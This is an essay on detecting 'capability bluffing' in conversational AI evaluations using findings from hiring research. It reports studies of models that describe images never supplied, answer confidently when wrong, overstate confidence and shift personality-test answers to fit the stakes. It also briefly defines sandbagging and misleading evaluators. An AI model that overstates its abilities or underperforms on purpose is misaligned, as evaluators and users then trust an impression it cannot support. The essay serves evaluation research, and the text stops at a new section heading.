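# Detecting capability bluffing in conversational AI evaluations with methods from personnel selection research

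## Conversational evaluations, capability bluffing and how hiring research judges a test

Developers, buyers and regulators judge AI models largely by conversation. Someone asks a model questions, a person or a program scores the answers, and evaluators infer from the score what the model can do. Employers judge job applicants in much the same way, and psychologists in personnel selection research have spent more than a century measuring how well interviews and tests predict job performance. They have had to deal with applicants who sound more capable than they are. AI models can do the same, so the field's findings on tests, graders and interviews may help evaluators notice when a model does.

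In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public practice questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, the model outscored every leading image-reading model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also explained its answers, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The model had learned patterns in the questions, but anyone who saw only its score and explanations would conclude that it could read X-rays.

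Large commercial models do something similar without special training. The same team wrote questions about images in 20 categories and sent them with no image attached. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators commonly use, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time. On six widely used benchmarks, four such models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images.

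### What counts as capability bluffing

Capability bluffing means giving evaluators an impression of ability that performance does not support. The definition applies regardless of intent, so it includes the text-only X-ray model, even though there is no reason to think the model intended to deceive anyone.

"Capability bluffing" is not an established term, but researchers have described parts of it under several names. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) discusses guessing and hallucination, which it defines as confident and plausible falsehoods. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), uses "bluffing" for overconfident answers in exams. Hiring psychologists use "faking" for an applicant distorting answers to get a better result, and "overclaiming" for someone claiming knowledge, skill or finished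 work that they do not have. Their wider term, "impression management", covers any attempt, honest or not, to influence how an assessor sees you.

Some AI researchers do include intent in the meaning of "bluffing". *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, reserves the word for deliberate exaggeration, in which a model presents itself as having more knowledge, resources or confidence than it has in order to gain an advantage or win trust. But an evaluator can rarely observe whether an exaggeration is deliberate. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it for treating anxiety. The model may lack the information and be completing a familiar pattern of text, its training may have rewarded agreement with users, or it may be pursuing an objective that the user's false belief would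 serve. The output is the same in each case. Shi and colleagues therefore define deception by its effect, as output that systematically creates or sustains false beliefs in the recipient, and treat the cause as a separate empirical question. The definition of capability bluffing applies that approach to the false belief that a model can do something.

This puts an innocent error and a calculated lie in the same class, even though they probably need different remedies. Shi and colleagues expect changes to the training signal to help with innocent errors, while calculated lies would call for constraints on the model's objectives. But an evaluator deciding whether to give a model some piece of work first needs to know whether the impression is true.

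Under this definition, a single answer seldom shows whether a model is bluffing. Many of the X-ray answers were correct but still helped create a false impression of sight. A wrong answer with a plain warning ("this is a guess") creates little false impression and so involves little bluffing.

Capability bluffing differs from sandbagging and contamination. In sandbagging, a model deliberately underperforms, so evaluators underestimate its ability instead of overestimating it. In contamination, test questions have leaked into the model's training data, so it can reproduce answers it has already seen. Fresh questions solve contamination, but the X-ray problem occurred even though the test questions were held out and the researchers started from a language model released a year before the benchmark to make leakage unlikely. Bluffing and contamination can also occur together. Asadi and colleagues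 found that merely naming the benchmark in the prompt raised models' accuracy, and they suspect a mix of learned question patterns and leaked test items.

AI researchers have built few tests for capability bluffing. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output and found that 76% concerned misleading users, while 16% concerned misleading evaluators. Models' claims about their own capabilities were among the least covered subjects.

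### Where bluffing can enter

A conversational evaluation is any test that assesses a model by its answers to questions. The main forms differ in who or what grades the answers, and each is vulnerable to bluffing at a different point.

The cheapest evaluations compare each response with a stored correct answer, so charm earns no credit. But most popular benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as an error, so a guess can raise the score and cannot lower it. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave a statistical-sounding term, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

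In other evaluations, a person marks answers against a rubric or compares two models' answers and votes for the better one. People can notice faults that an answer key cannot record, but a voter who does not know the right answer has to go by how the response reads, which is a poor guide. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download. Each question had a complete version and one without its key reference, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A careful respondent would ask which chief. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time, and 52% of the answers they did give were wrong.

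Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but hedging is a very weak sign of error. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, guessing that the more hedged answer is wrong, and tossing a coin when they tie, is correct 56% of the time.

In the same study, two of the authors scored the responses, and on a shared sample they agreed on correctness 92.5% of the time. An audit then found that both had marked as incorrect many replies that only asked for the missing information, although their own rubric counted such replies as abstentions. The team reclassified 247 replies. The graders' agreement had not revealed the error because both made it, and the error affected responses that had not bluffed.

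Because human graders are slow and expensive, many evaluators use a second model to grade answers. This gives bluffing another chance to succeed, since the grading model may mark a fluent wrong answer as correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that incorrect bluffs may occasionally pass as correct in benchmarks that use model graders.

Finally, an evaluator can ask the model whether it can do a task, whether it did it, and how sure it is. The model then supplies both the answer and the evidence for it. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports a test that asked four model families for their confidence. The models expressed moderate confidence in correct factual answers and high confidence in fabrications. On a scale where 1 means that stated confidence separates the two perfectly and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance, the results ranged from 0.28 to 0.36,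 so taking the models' confidence at face value would be worse than ignoring it.

If higher professed confidence reliably went with worse performance, an evaluator could still use it by interpreting it in reverse. But Sadi and colleagues, who coded the hedges that models produced unprompted, found that higher confidence went weakly with better performance. The two studies used different models and different measures of confidence, so they don't contradict each other outright. They do suggest that an evaluator cannot know in advance whether a given model's professed confidence indicates better or worse performance.

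### The vocabulary of hiring research

Each of these forms produces a score, and people care about the score because of what it predicts. Hiring research has terms for the parts of that prediction. The predictor is the test score that an employer uses to choose a candidate. The criterion is the later performance that the score should predict, often measured by a supervisor's rating of overall job performance. The construct is the ability or trait that the test's designers want to measure. For the X-ray benchmark, the predictor is the share of questions answered correctly, the construct is skill at reading X-rays, and a sensible criterion would be accuracy on real patients' scans. The text-only model scored high on the predictor even though it had no skill at reading X-rays.

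Psychologists also distinguish constructs, the skills or traits a test measures, from the methods used to measure them. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, a 2023 commentary on hiring tests, point out that an employer can use an interview or a work sample to measure virtually any skill or trait. Readers therefore can't tell what a test measured from the name of its method, and this also applies to AI tests described as "question answering".

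A test for people can often work even when its questions are only loosely linked to the construct, because people fail in familiar ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) made this assumption explicit. It treats a person's grasp of a concept, such as the haiku, as a function f that labels every relevant example valid or invalid, and calls the correct function f*. Countless wrong versions of f are possible, but people hold only a few of them. For example, someone who believes that a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, such that any person who answers all of them correctly must have f = f*. The inference carries over to models if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Otherwise, a model can pass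 the keystone and still lack the concept.

To test this, the team used definitions as the keystone for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it, and about 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also made errors a little over a quarter of the time when telling true examples from false ones, where guessing would be wrong half the time. These rates come from models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which newer systems have long overtaken, so they shouldn't be quoted as current. Whatever the exact rates, a test that is valid for people needs fresh evidence before anyone trusts it for models.

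### What a correlation of 0.4 buys

Hiring researchers summarize that kind of evidence with the validity coefficient, the correlation between predictor and criterion across many candidates. A value of 0 means the test does not predict the criterion at all, and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. Good hiring tests have a coefficient of around 0.4.

Suppose a test has a validity of 0.4, and test scores and job performance both follow bell curves. If an employer hires the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants, the chance that this person would also have been the better worker is 1/2 + arcsin(0.4)/π, or about 63%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. If one applicant scored a standard deviation above the average and the other a standard deviation below it (roughly the 84th and 16th percentiles), the chance rises to only 73%.

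Even a test that hiring psychologists consider good is often wrong about individuals, so when one model scores slightly higher than another in a single evaluation, it may not be the better model.

### Old and new estimates

For two decades the standard figures came from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who in 1998 summarised the existing meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Their summary made general mental ability, which intelligence tests measure, central to hiring. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues recalculated the figures, and most of them fell. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two sets of figures and adds later updates.

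| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Standard deviation across settings | Value exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 (later update: 0.23) | 0.14 | 0.13 |
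| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

A structured interview puts fixed, job-related questions to every candidate and rates the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample, the candidate does a representative piece of the job. An unstructured interview is a free conversation. Of the methods in the table, it is the most similar to an evaluator chatting with a model to form an impression of it. At the unstructured interview's validity of 0.19, the higher-rated of two random applicants is the better worker about 56% of the time.

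The later figure for mental ability comes from a meta-analysis that Griebe and colleagues presented in 2022. The data behind the 1998 estimate were at least 50 years old, while Griebe and colleagues pooled 113 studies from this century. They found a mean correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.23 after. They suspect that the work has changed. Manufacturing dominated the old data, while employers now also count teamwork and helpfulness as part of doing a job well, and these depend less on mental ability.

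### Range restriction

Newer data explain some of the differences between the columns. Much of the rest comes from a statistical correction.

An employer can observe job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired them on the strength of a test, their scores are all fairly high and vary too little to predict much about who does better. Height likewise predicts little about who does better in professional basketball, where nearly everyone is tall. Psychologists call this effect range restriction. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* distinguishes a direct form, where the employer selected people on the test itself, from an indirect form, where it selected them on something else that correlates with the test. Both make the observed validity too low.

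The remedy is to estimate what the correlation would have been among all the applicants. Let U be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired, and let r be the observed correlation. The usual formula for direct restriction gives a corrected value of U·r / √(1 + (U² − 1)·r²). If the hired group has half the spread of the applicants, U is 2 and a small correlation nearly doubles, for example from 0.20 to 0.38. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* uses the same ratio to show how much the correction can raise a correlation, and objects that few of the original studies reported the spreads, so analysts had to extrapolate from those that did.

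Sackett and colleagues identified the error in the extrapolation. In a predictive validity study, researchers test applicants, the employer hires some of them, and performance data come later. In a concurrent study, researchers test current employees. Only predictive studies show the spread of applicants' scores, so the correction factors came from them. But the employees in a concurrent study almost never got their jobs through the test under study, so their scores usually have close to the full range. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses were concurrent, yet analysts had been applying a large correction to all of them.

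An invented example shows the size of the error. A test has a true validity of 0.30 among applicants. Of a hundred studies, twenty are predictive, with the spread of scores cut in half, and their observed correlation is about 0.16. The other eighty are concurrent, with no restriction, and their observed correlation is 0.30. The average is 0.27. The older practice applied the correction from the predictive studies to that average, which gives 0.49 instead of the true 0.30.

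Sackett and colleagues proposed correcting for range restriction only where there is a sound basis for estimating it, instead of applying a uniform correction. SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, paraphrased the principle as "when in doubt, don't correct." The recalculated figures still include a correction for noise in the criterion, because supervisors' ratings measure performance imperfectly.

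Oh, Le and Roth dispute the lower numbers in a critique that identifies conditions under which range restriction matters in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues grant that it can matter, but by their calculation the employer must have hired on something that correlates above 0.70 with the test and taken no more than about one applicant in ten. They think it implausible that the average study met both conditions. Neighbouring fields have the same argument. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a meta-analysis of admissions tests, reports that one side would raise its raw correlations by up to 30% and the other by anything from 30% to over 70%. In its worked example, the raw correlation implies an entering class improved by 18 candidates for every 179 offers, which rises to 23 with a 30% correction and 30 with a 70% correction.

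The ranking matters more here than the exact values. Critics and defenders alike would rank structured interviews well above unstructured ones, and that ranking already appeared in the 1998 figures.

### The spread behind the averages

Schmidt and Hunter's summary gave only averages, which encouraged readers to expect the average result wherever they used a method. The right-hand columns of the table show that results vary widely between settings. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of settings ranges from 0.18 to 0.66, so an employer who adopts one may get a very good test or a rather weak one. For unstructured interviews, the bottom of the range is about zero, so in roughly one setting in ten the interview has no predictive value.

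Questionnaires about a person's past, scored with weights derived from data on who performed well, average 0.38, slightly less than structured interviews. But their low end is higher, at 0.26 compared with 0.18 for interviews, and Sackett and colleagues remark that a cautious employer might prefer the questionnaires for that reason.

Some of the variation must come from quality, since the statistics include badly made interviews along with good ones. Hough and Oswald instead stress the match between what a test measures and what it has to predict. They cite research on medical schools in which tests of interpersonal judgement predicted students' performance at schools oriented towards patient care but not at schools oriented towards basic science. The tests were equally good in both places, but what they had to predict was different. Hough and Oswald therefore find it "somewhat unhelpful"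 to rank methods by their average validity for overall performance. This seems right, and it applies at least as strongly to AI models, which customers use for far more varied tasks than an employer gives one employee.

### Signs and samples

The methods near the top of the recalculated list are closely related to the job. In 1968, Wernimont and Campbell distinguished between tests that look for signs and tests that take samples. Signs are traits, such as intelligence or conscientiousness, that someone believes matter for the work. Samples are pieces of the work itself or behaviour very much like it. A typing test for a typist is a sample, and a questionnaire about diligence is a sign. A "tell me about a time when" interview question is closer to a sample, because it asks about past behaviour on similar tasks.

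Sackett and colleagues read their results as support for samples. Structured interviews, job knowledge tests, work samples and data-weighted questionnaires about a person's past all predict job performance better than general measures of ability or personality. Assessment centres, which are in effect work samples for managers, joined that group after an update put their validity at 0.33. Making a test even slightly more specific to the job seems to help. When personality questionnaires cover behaviour at work instead of behaviour in general, the validity of emotional stability rises from 0.09 to 0.23, and that of conscientiousness from 0.21 to 0.25.

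Samples suit candidates who already have the skill, but are of little use for people the employer intends to train. They also take time and money to build for each job, whereas a mental ability test is available ready-made. And a test can look like a sample but work as a sign. The X-ray benchmark seems to consist of tasks from a radiologist's job, but a model could pass it without doing the part that matters, looking at the X-ray.

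Personality questionnaires are at the other end, with modest validity. They also rely entirely on what applicants choose to report about themselves, and applicants who want the job have a reason to answer favorably.

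## Faking in personality tests, by job applicants and by language models

A typical personality questionnaire asks applicants how well statements such as "I worry about things" describe them. The flattering answer is usually obvious, and the employer cannot check it. In *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*, Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007) point out that ability tests are different because an applicant who wants to give the right answer still has to recognise it.

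Psychologists have studied this weakness of questionnaires at length. Michael Campion, one of five former journal editors who contributed to the article, counted 112 articles on faking in personality tests up to May 2002. Of these, 39 were about whether people can distort their scores, and nearly all found that they can.

### Why people fake

*A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2006) treats faking as the product of capacity, willingness and opportunity. The model is about interviews but draws on research into personality tests. Capacity includes verbal and social skill, cognitive ability and knowledge of what the test measures. Willingness depends on personality, integrity and the perceived risk of getting caught. Opportunity comes from the test itself, for example from questions with an obvious purpose and answers that nobody can verify. *Faking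 in Personality Assessment* (2011) applies a very similar model to questionnaires.

The factors multiply, so if one of them is zero, nobody fakes. But each factor is the sum of several ingredients, so an employer who removes one source of opportunity usually leaves others. The model predicts only whether people will fake, not whether they will succeed. An employer who verifies applicants' stories afterwards may catch lies without preventing any.

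Expectancy theory, which Victor Vroom proposed in 1964 to explain motivation at work, implies that applicants are more willing to fake when they want the job ("valence"), think good answers would help them get it ("instrumentality") and believe they can produce such answers ("expectancy"). Someone who badly wants the job but thinks the employer ignores the questionnaire has little reason to fake their answers.

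People adapt their faking to the job. Levashina and Campion expect applicants to imitate their idea of the ideal employee, who may differ from an ideal person. Their example is the question "Can you handle seeing someone suffer?" Someone trying to look kind would say no, but an applicant for a nursing job should say yes.

Some of these conditions carry over easily to language models. Models have the capacity to fake because they write fluently and were probably trained on a lot of text about personality tests and occupations. The opportunity to fake depends on the test, so models have it whenever human test-takers do.

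Willingness to fake is harder to carry over from applicants to models. Applicants fake because they expect a reward, whereas a model may have received its reward during training. If training favoured answers that make a good impression, the model may keep giving them even when nothing depends on the conversation. Evaluators usually cannot inspect how the model was trained. Instrumentality is easier to study because its counterpart is the information in a prompt about which answers would win, which researchers can vary.

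Applicants can fake without deliberately lying. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, adopt a classification by Griffith and colleagues that includes "reactive responding", in which applicants choose the answers the organisation seems to want without considering whether they are true. This is probably the closest human parallel to a model's behaviour, since it doesn't require a true self to misrepresent.

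### How much people fake

In 1999, Viswesvaran and Ones pooled experiments in which researchers told people to make the best possible impression. The experiments covered the five broad traits that most questionnaires measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. When one group answered honestly and another faked, the fakers scored roughly half to two-thirds of a standard deviation higher. Among people who did both, scores for conscientiousness and emotional stability were about 0.9 standard deviations higher when they faked, enough to move an average person to about the 82nd percentile.

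Real applicants seem to fake less than study participants who are told to fake. In 2006, Birkeland and colleagues compared applicants with non-applicants across 33 studies. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. The pattern was different for some jobs, such as sales, which is what we would expect if applicants imitate the ideal employee for the job.

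Applicants and non-applicants may differ in their actual personalities, so some of these gaps may not be due to faking. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Hu and Connelly, avoids this problem by pooling 20 studies that tested the same people twice, once as applicants and once with little at stake. Scores were moderately higher when people were applying. The difference was larger in studies that tested people as applicants first.

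Studies that instruct people to fake a personality test measure how much they can fake, while studies of real job applicants measure how much people fake when the choice is theirs. Similarly, a test that instructs a language model to bluff measures its ability to bluff, and may greatly overestimate how often it bluffs unprompted.

### Whether faking harms selection

Faking does harm when some applicants inflate their scores more than others. If all applicants inflated their scores by the same amount, their ranking and the test's validity would stay the same. Levashina and Campion compare such uniform inflation to dressing up for an interview, which everyone does and every interviewer expects.

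Suppose that ability correlates 0.5 with job performance. Each applicant's test score is their ability plus bluffing, which varies as much as ability does but is unrelated to either ability or performance. The score then has twice the variance of ability alone, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large. Its covariance with performance is unchanged, so the correlation falls to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. An employer who picks the higher scorer of two random applicants now gets the better worker about 62% of the time, down from 67%.

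The result depends on the assumption that bluffing is unrelated to performance. If bluffing has a correlation of c with performance, the test's validity becomes (0.5 + c)/√2, which exceeds the original 0.5 once c is above about 0.21. So faking could improve a test if good fakers are also noticeably better workers.

Some psychologists think that the ability to fake a personality test is useful at work. In the discussion that Morgeson and colleagues published, John Hollenbeck asked how someone who cannot fake a questionnaire item could smile at Disney's visitors every day. Kevin Murphy worried more about people who fail to fake when the situation calls for it. Robert Hogan and colleagues argue more fully that people manage their reputations all the time, so the social skill that helps them give appealing answers on a questionnaire also makes them appealing colleagues.

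Some evidence supports this view. Tett and Simonet, who oppose the view, cite research by Ingold and colleagues in which people who faked more on a personality test received higher performance ratings from their supervisors. They also cite studies in which skill at working out what an assessor is looking for predicted job performance, even after researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

Tett and Simonet object that when applicants fake their answers, a personality test no longer measures what the employer thinks it measures. They imagine a company that uses a test of conscientiousness to hire wedding planners, who have to keep track of invitations, menus and budgets. If the test predicts performance ratings only because people who fake well also impress their bosses, the company still doesn't know who will keep track of the invitations. The ratings may be inflated too, since these people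 can also explain away their failures at work. A company that values social skill could measure it separately.

They add that people who are low on a trait have the most room to exaggerate it, so the biggest fakers may be the opposite of what the employer wants. They cite a study by Peterson and colleagues in which faking on a conscientiousness scale was associated with more misconduct at work.

For a long time, the evidence was evenly divided on whether faking affects a test's validity, meaning its ability to predict performance. Campion counted eight studies that found an effect and ten that did not. More recent meta-analyses suggest that faking does reduce validity. *Evaluating the impact of faking on the criterion-related validity of personality assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2025) compared honest respondents with motivated ones (applicants or people told to fake) in 80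 paired samples. On average, validity was at least 0.05 lower in the motivated groups for each of the five broad traits, which is a substantial loss for questionnaires whose validity seldom exceeds 0.25.

Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, also found consistently higher validity when little was at stake. Tett co-wrote that paper, so the similar result from Speer's separate team adds support. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, likewise conclude from the meta-analyses that faking lowers validity.

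Faking can lead to many bad hires even when it lowers the correlation only slightly, because fakers gather at the top of the ranking. Suppose that 95 of 100 applicants answer honestly, and that among them the test correlates 0.5 with performance. The other five are average workers who fake scores two standard deviations above the honest average. The correlation across all 100 applicants is still about 0.44. But only about two honest applicants score as high as the fakers, so an employer who hires the top seven will hire all five fakers.

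Morgeson and colleagues cite studies in which faking left validity unchanged but altered who got the job. The problem grows as employers become more selective and hire strictly from the top. Griffith and colleagues retested successful applicants six months after hiring, and Tett and Simonet report that the later, presumably more honest scores would have led to substantially different hiring choices. Someone who picks one model from the top of a leaderboard is like a very selective employer, so how the top models got their scores matters more to them than the leaderboard's average accuracy.

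### Attempts to stop it

Employers have tried to catch fakers with social desirability scales, which ask about virtues that almost nobody has. An applicant who agrees with "I have never been late for anything" is probably exaggerating. In the experiments that Viswesvaran and Ones pooled, people told to fake raised their scores on these scales even more than their personality scores.

Yet using the scales has generally not made personality tests more valid, according to Connelly and Chang's *A Meta-Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*. They considered three possible reasons: faking may do little harm, the scales may measure it badly, or the scales may pick up real virtues along with false ones. The newer meta-analyses make the first explanation less likely. If the third is right, an unusually punctual applicant would lose points for telling the truth. Questionnaires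 that ask about invented things avoid this problem, because nobody can truthfully claim to know something that doesn't exist.

Employers can instead try to reduce applicants' willingness to fake by warning them that faking can be detected, and perhaps that anyone caught will be rejected. Dwight and Donovan found in a 2003 meta-analysis that warnings lowered scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, which would remove only about half of the gap that Birkeland and colleagues found for conscientiousness. A warning also works only on applicants who believe it, and the employer's claim is partly a bluff because the available scales detect faking poorly.

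Forced-choice questionnaires reduce the opportunity to fake. The applicant has to say which of two statements is more accurate, such as "I finish what I start" or "I stay calm under pressure", instead of rating each separately. If the two statements are equally attractive, the applicant has no obvious way to look good on both. Cao and Drasgow found in a 2019 meta-analysis that scores on such questionnaires rise only slightly on average when the stakes are high.

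Test designers have difficulty keeping the statements equally attractive, however, because their appeal depends on the job. An applicant to an emergency call centre can guess that calm matters more. The simplest scoring method also gives a point to one trait and withholds it from another with each choice, so every applicant ends up with the same total. The scores show that a person is more diligent than calm, but not whether they are more diligent than another applicant. Newer statistical models can recover comparisons between people, but they require more complicated test design.

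Campion found only ten studies on reducing faking, three of which reported some success, and concluded that no technique solved the problem adequately. Hogrefe, a test publisher with an interest in defending its products, concedes that its safeguards can show that a result deserves caution but cannot prove that someone faked.

Chatbots have since made faking easier. Phillips and Robie (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Jasper and Google Bard a job description, asked them for the ideal answers to personality tests, and compared the results with those of students given the same task. GPT-4 did best overall, on both forced-choice and ordinary questions. These models are old, and applicants can now use much better ones.

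The case for faking as a useful skill is weaker when applicants can copy a chatbot's answers. Copying shows only that an applicant has access to a chatbot, whereas faking unaided shows at least some understanding of what the job requires.

### When the model is the applicant

Phillips and Robie instructed the chatbots in their experiment to look good. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models shift their answers when a prompt only describes a situation in which some answers would be advantageous.

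They measured the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy in seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their test, TRAIT, has about 1,000 everyday situations for each trait. Each situation has four possible responses, two typical of people high on the trait and two of people low on it. The score is the share of high-trait responses.

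In the baseline condition, the model was told that its answers were private and would not be judged. Two other prompts gave it a reason to look good. One described an application to work at a psychological treatment centre, and the other described a court's review of whether the subject was ready to return to society. Two more prompts made dark traits potentially useful. One described a senior job that involved imposing painful cuts on employees, and the other described a forensic evaluation in which signs of impairment could lead to treatment instead of harsh custody. None of the prompts included instructions on how to answer.

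Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when the prompt gave them a reason to look good, especially for the job at the treatment centre. All seven also scored lower on psychopathy for that job, although several had started near zero. In the court review the changes were smaller, and the psychopathy scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 went up. The prompts that favoured dark traits raised most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism, again mainly in the job version, but less consistently.

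Popa and colleagues then gave the models explicit instructions. When the prompt for the senior job told them to project a ruthless profile, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. The models could evidently produce much darker profiles than they had when the prompt only hinted. People also fake more when instructed to than they do as job applicants. Safety training may also have limited how much some models faked. GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to between 37% and 61% of the items under explicit instructions, particularly in the court version.

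These results fit Levashina and Campion's prediction that candidates distort their answers in the direction the job rewards. The same model could look gentler for a clinic job and more ruthless for a restructuring job. But the results don't show that the models were trying to get the job. A model that answers like a typical clinic worker would produce the same shift, and Popa and colleagues decline to interpret the results as intentional impression management.

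The design can't separate these explanations because the prompts changed the role along with the stakes. A cleaner test would keep the job the same and vary only whether the answers count towards the decision. The study also used only one wording for each condition, because earlier work suggested that paraphrases make little difference to TRAIT scores.

### Whether the profiles mean anything

Job applicants can give false answers on a personality test because they have a personality to misrepresent, but it is uncertain whether a language model's personality scores describe any stable behaviour.

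In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-control, then observed their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they used a card game in which the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with gains for good cards and losses for bad ones. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model about a moral dilemma, then asked again after adding a user's contrary opinion, and checked whether its answer changed. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

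Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also told models to adopt particular personalities. Prompts for an agreeable personality greatly increased self-reported agreeableness but had little or inconsistent effect on sycophancy. Prompts for self-control changed the questionnaire answers but did not reliably change risk-taking in the card game. So a prompt can change how a model describes itself with little change in how it behaves.

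The training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant made the questionnaire scores much steadier from one run to the next, but the scores still predicted little. Consistency is therefore not a good reason to trust a model's answers, though an evaluator would be inclined to trust a person who answered so steadily. The study covered models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and left out reasoning models, so newer systems may behave differently.

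*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) offers an explanation for such poor predictions. Many questionnaires include statements worded in opposite directions, so an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who tends to choose high numbers regardless of content will agree with both.

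On a scale from 1 to 5 with midpoint 3, let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward statements and R the average answer to the reversed ones. Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait as 3 + (F − R)/2 and the response bias as (F + R)/2 − 3. On an anxiety questionnaire, a person who averages 4 on the forward statements and 2 on the reversed ones gets a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0, which indicates an anxious person who answers according to what the statements say. A model that averages 4 on both gets a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1, which indicates a tendency to choose high numbers rather than anxiety. With only forward statements, the two would have looked equally anxious.

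The team gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number to every statement. Some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so a general habit of agreeing with the user cannot explain the bias. The ten commercial models were less biased than the rest, but more biased than the average person.

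The bias also makes poor tests look reliable. Psychologists usually check whether answers to the items of a scale agree, since items that measure the same trait should get similar answers. Across 29 scales and tasks, agreement among the models' answers was high when all the items were keyed in the same direction and fell to about zero when half were reversed. The correlation between the share of reversed items and this agreement was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. An evaluator could therefore produce almost any personality profile for a model by choosing which items to include.

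The results may also explain some of what Han and colleagues found, since scores that mostly reflect response bias would not predict behaviour well. But Meyer and colleagues found response bias in behavioural tasks too. For example, a model that tends to choose the lottery labelled B will seem risk-seeking if B is always the risky one. So if questionnaire scores don't match behaviour, either one could have been measured badly.

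This criticism applies less to Popa and colleagues' results. TRAIT shuffles its response options, so a preference for a particular position should favour high-trait and low-trait responses about equally. The shifts between prompts are therefore probably real changes in how the models responded to the content. But Han and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the scores describe how the models would behave in a clinic or a boardroom.

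### From personality to ability

None of these experiments on models asked about ability, so they can't show that a model will overstate its skills when a contract is at stake. But they suggest looking at questions such as "Can you read chest X-rays?", which ask about ability but resemble personality items because the favourable answer is obvious and can't be checked within the conversation. Asking the model to diagnose an X-ray makes faking harder, because the model has to find the right answer. It might still do so without using the skill the test is supposed to measure, as the text-only X-ray model did.

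Evaluators who ask models about their abilities could borrow a check from this research. They could ask the same questions with and without telling the model that a selection decision depends on its answers, keeping the job description identical in both prompts. If the model claims more ability when told about the decision, then the stakes, and not just the role, affect its claims.

A second check is to word half the questions in reverse. A model that agrees both that it can reliably audit a company's accounts and that it often misses errors in them shows a response bias, so its claim to be a good auditor deserves no weight. A model that passes both checks has answered consistently but may still be wrong about its ability, so the evaluator has to test it by giving it some accounts to audit.

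## What models say they can do or have done, compared with what they did

A model about to audit a company's accounts can make a claim about its ability by predicting that it will do the job well. Once it has finished, it can report that it checked every invoice, and a log of its actions may show whether that report is true.

### People's estimates of their own ability

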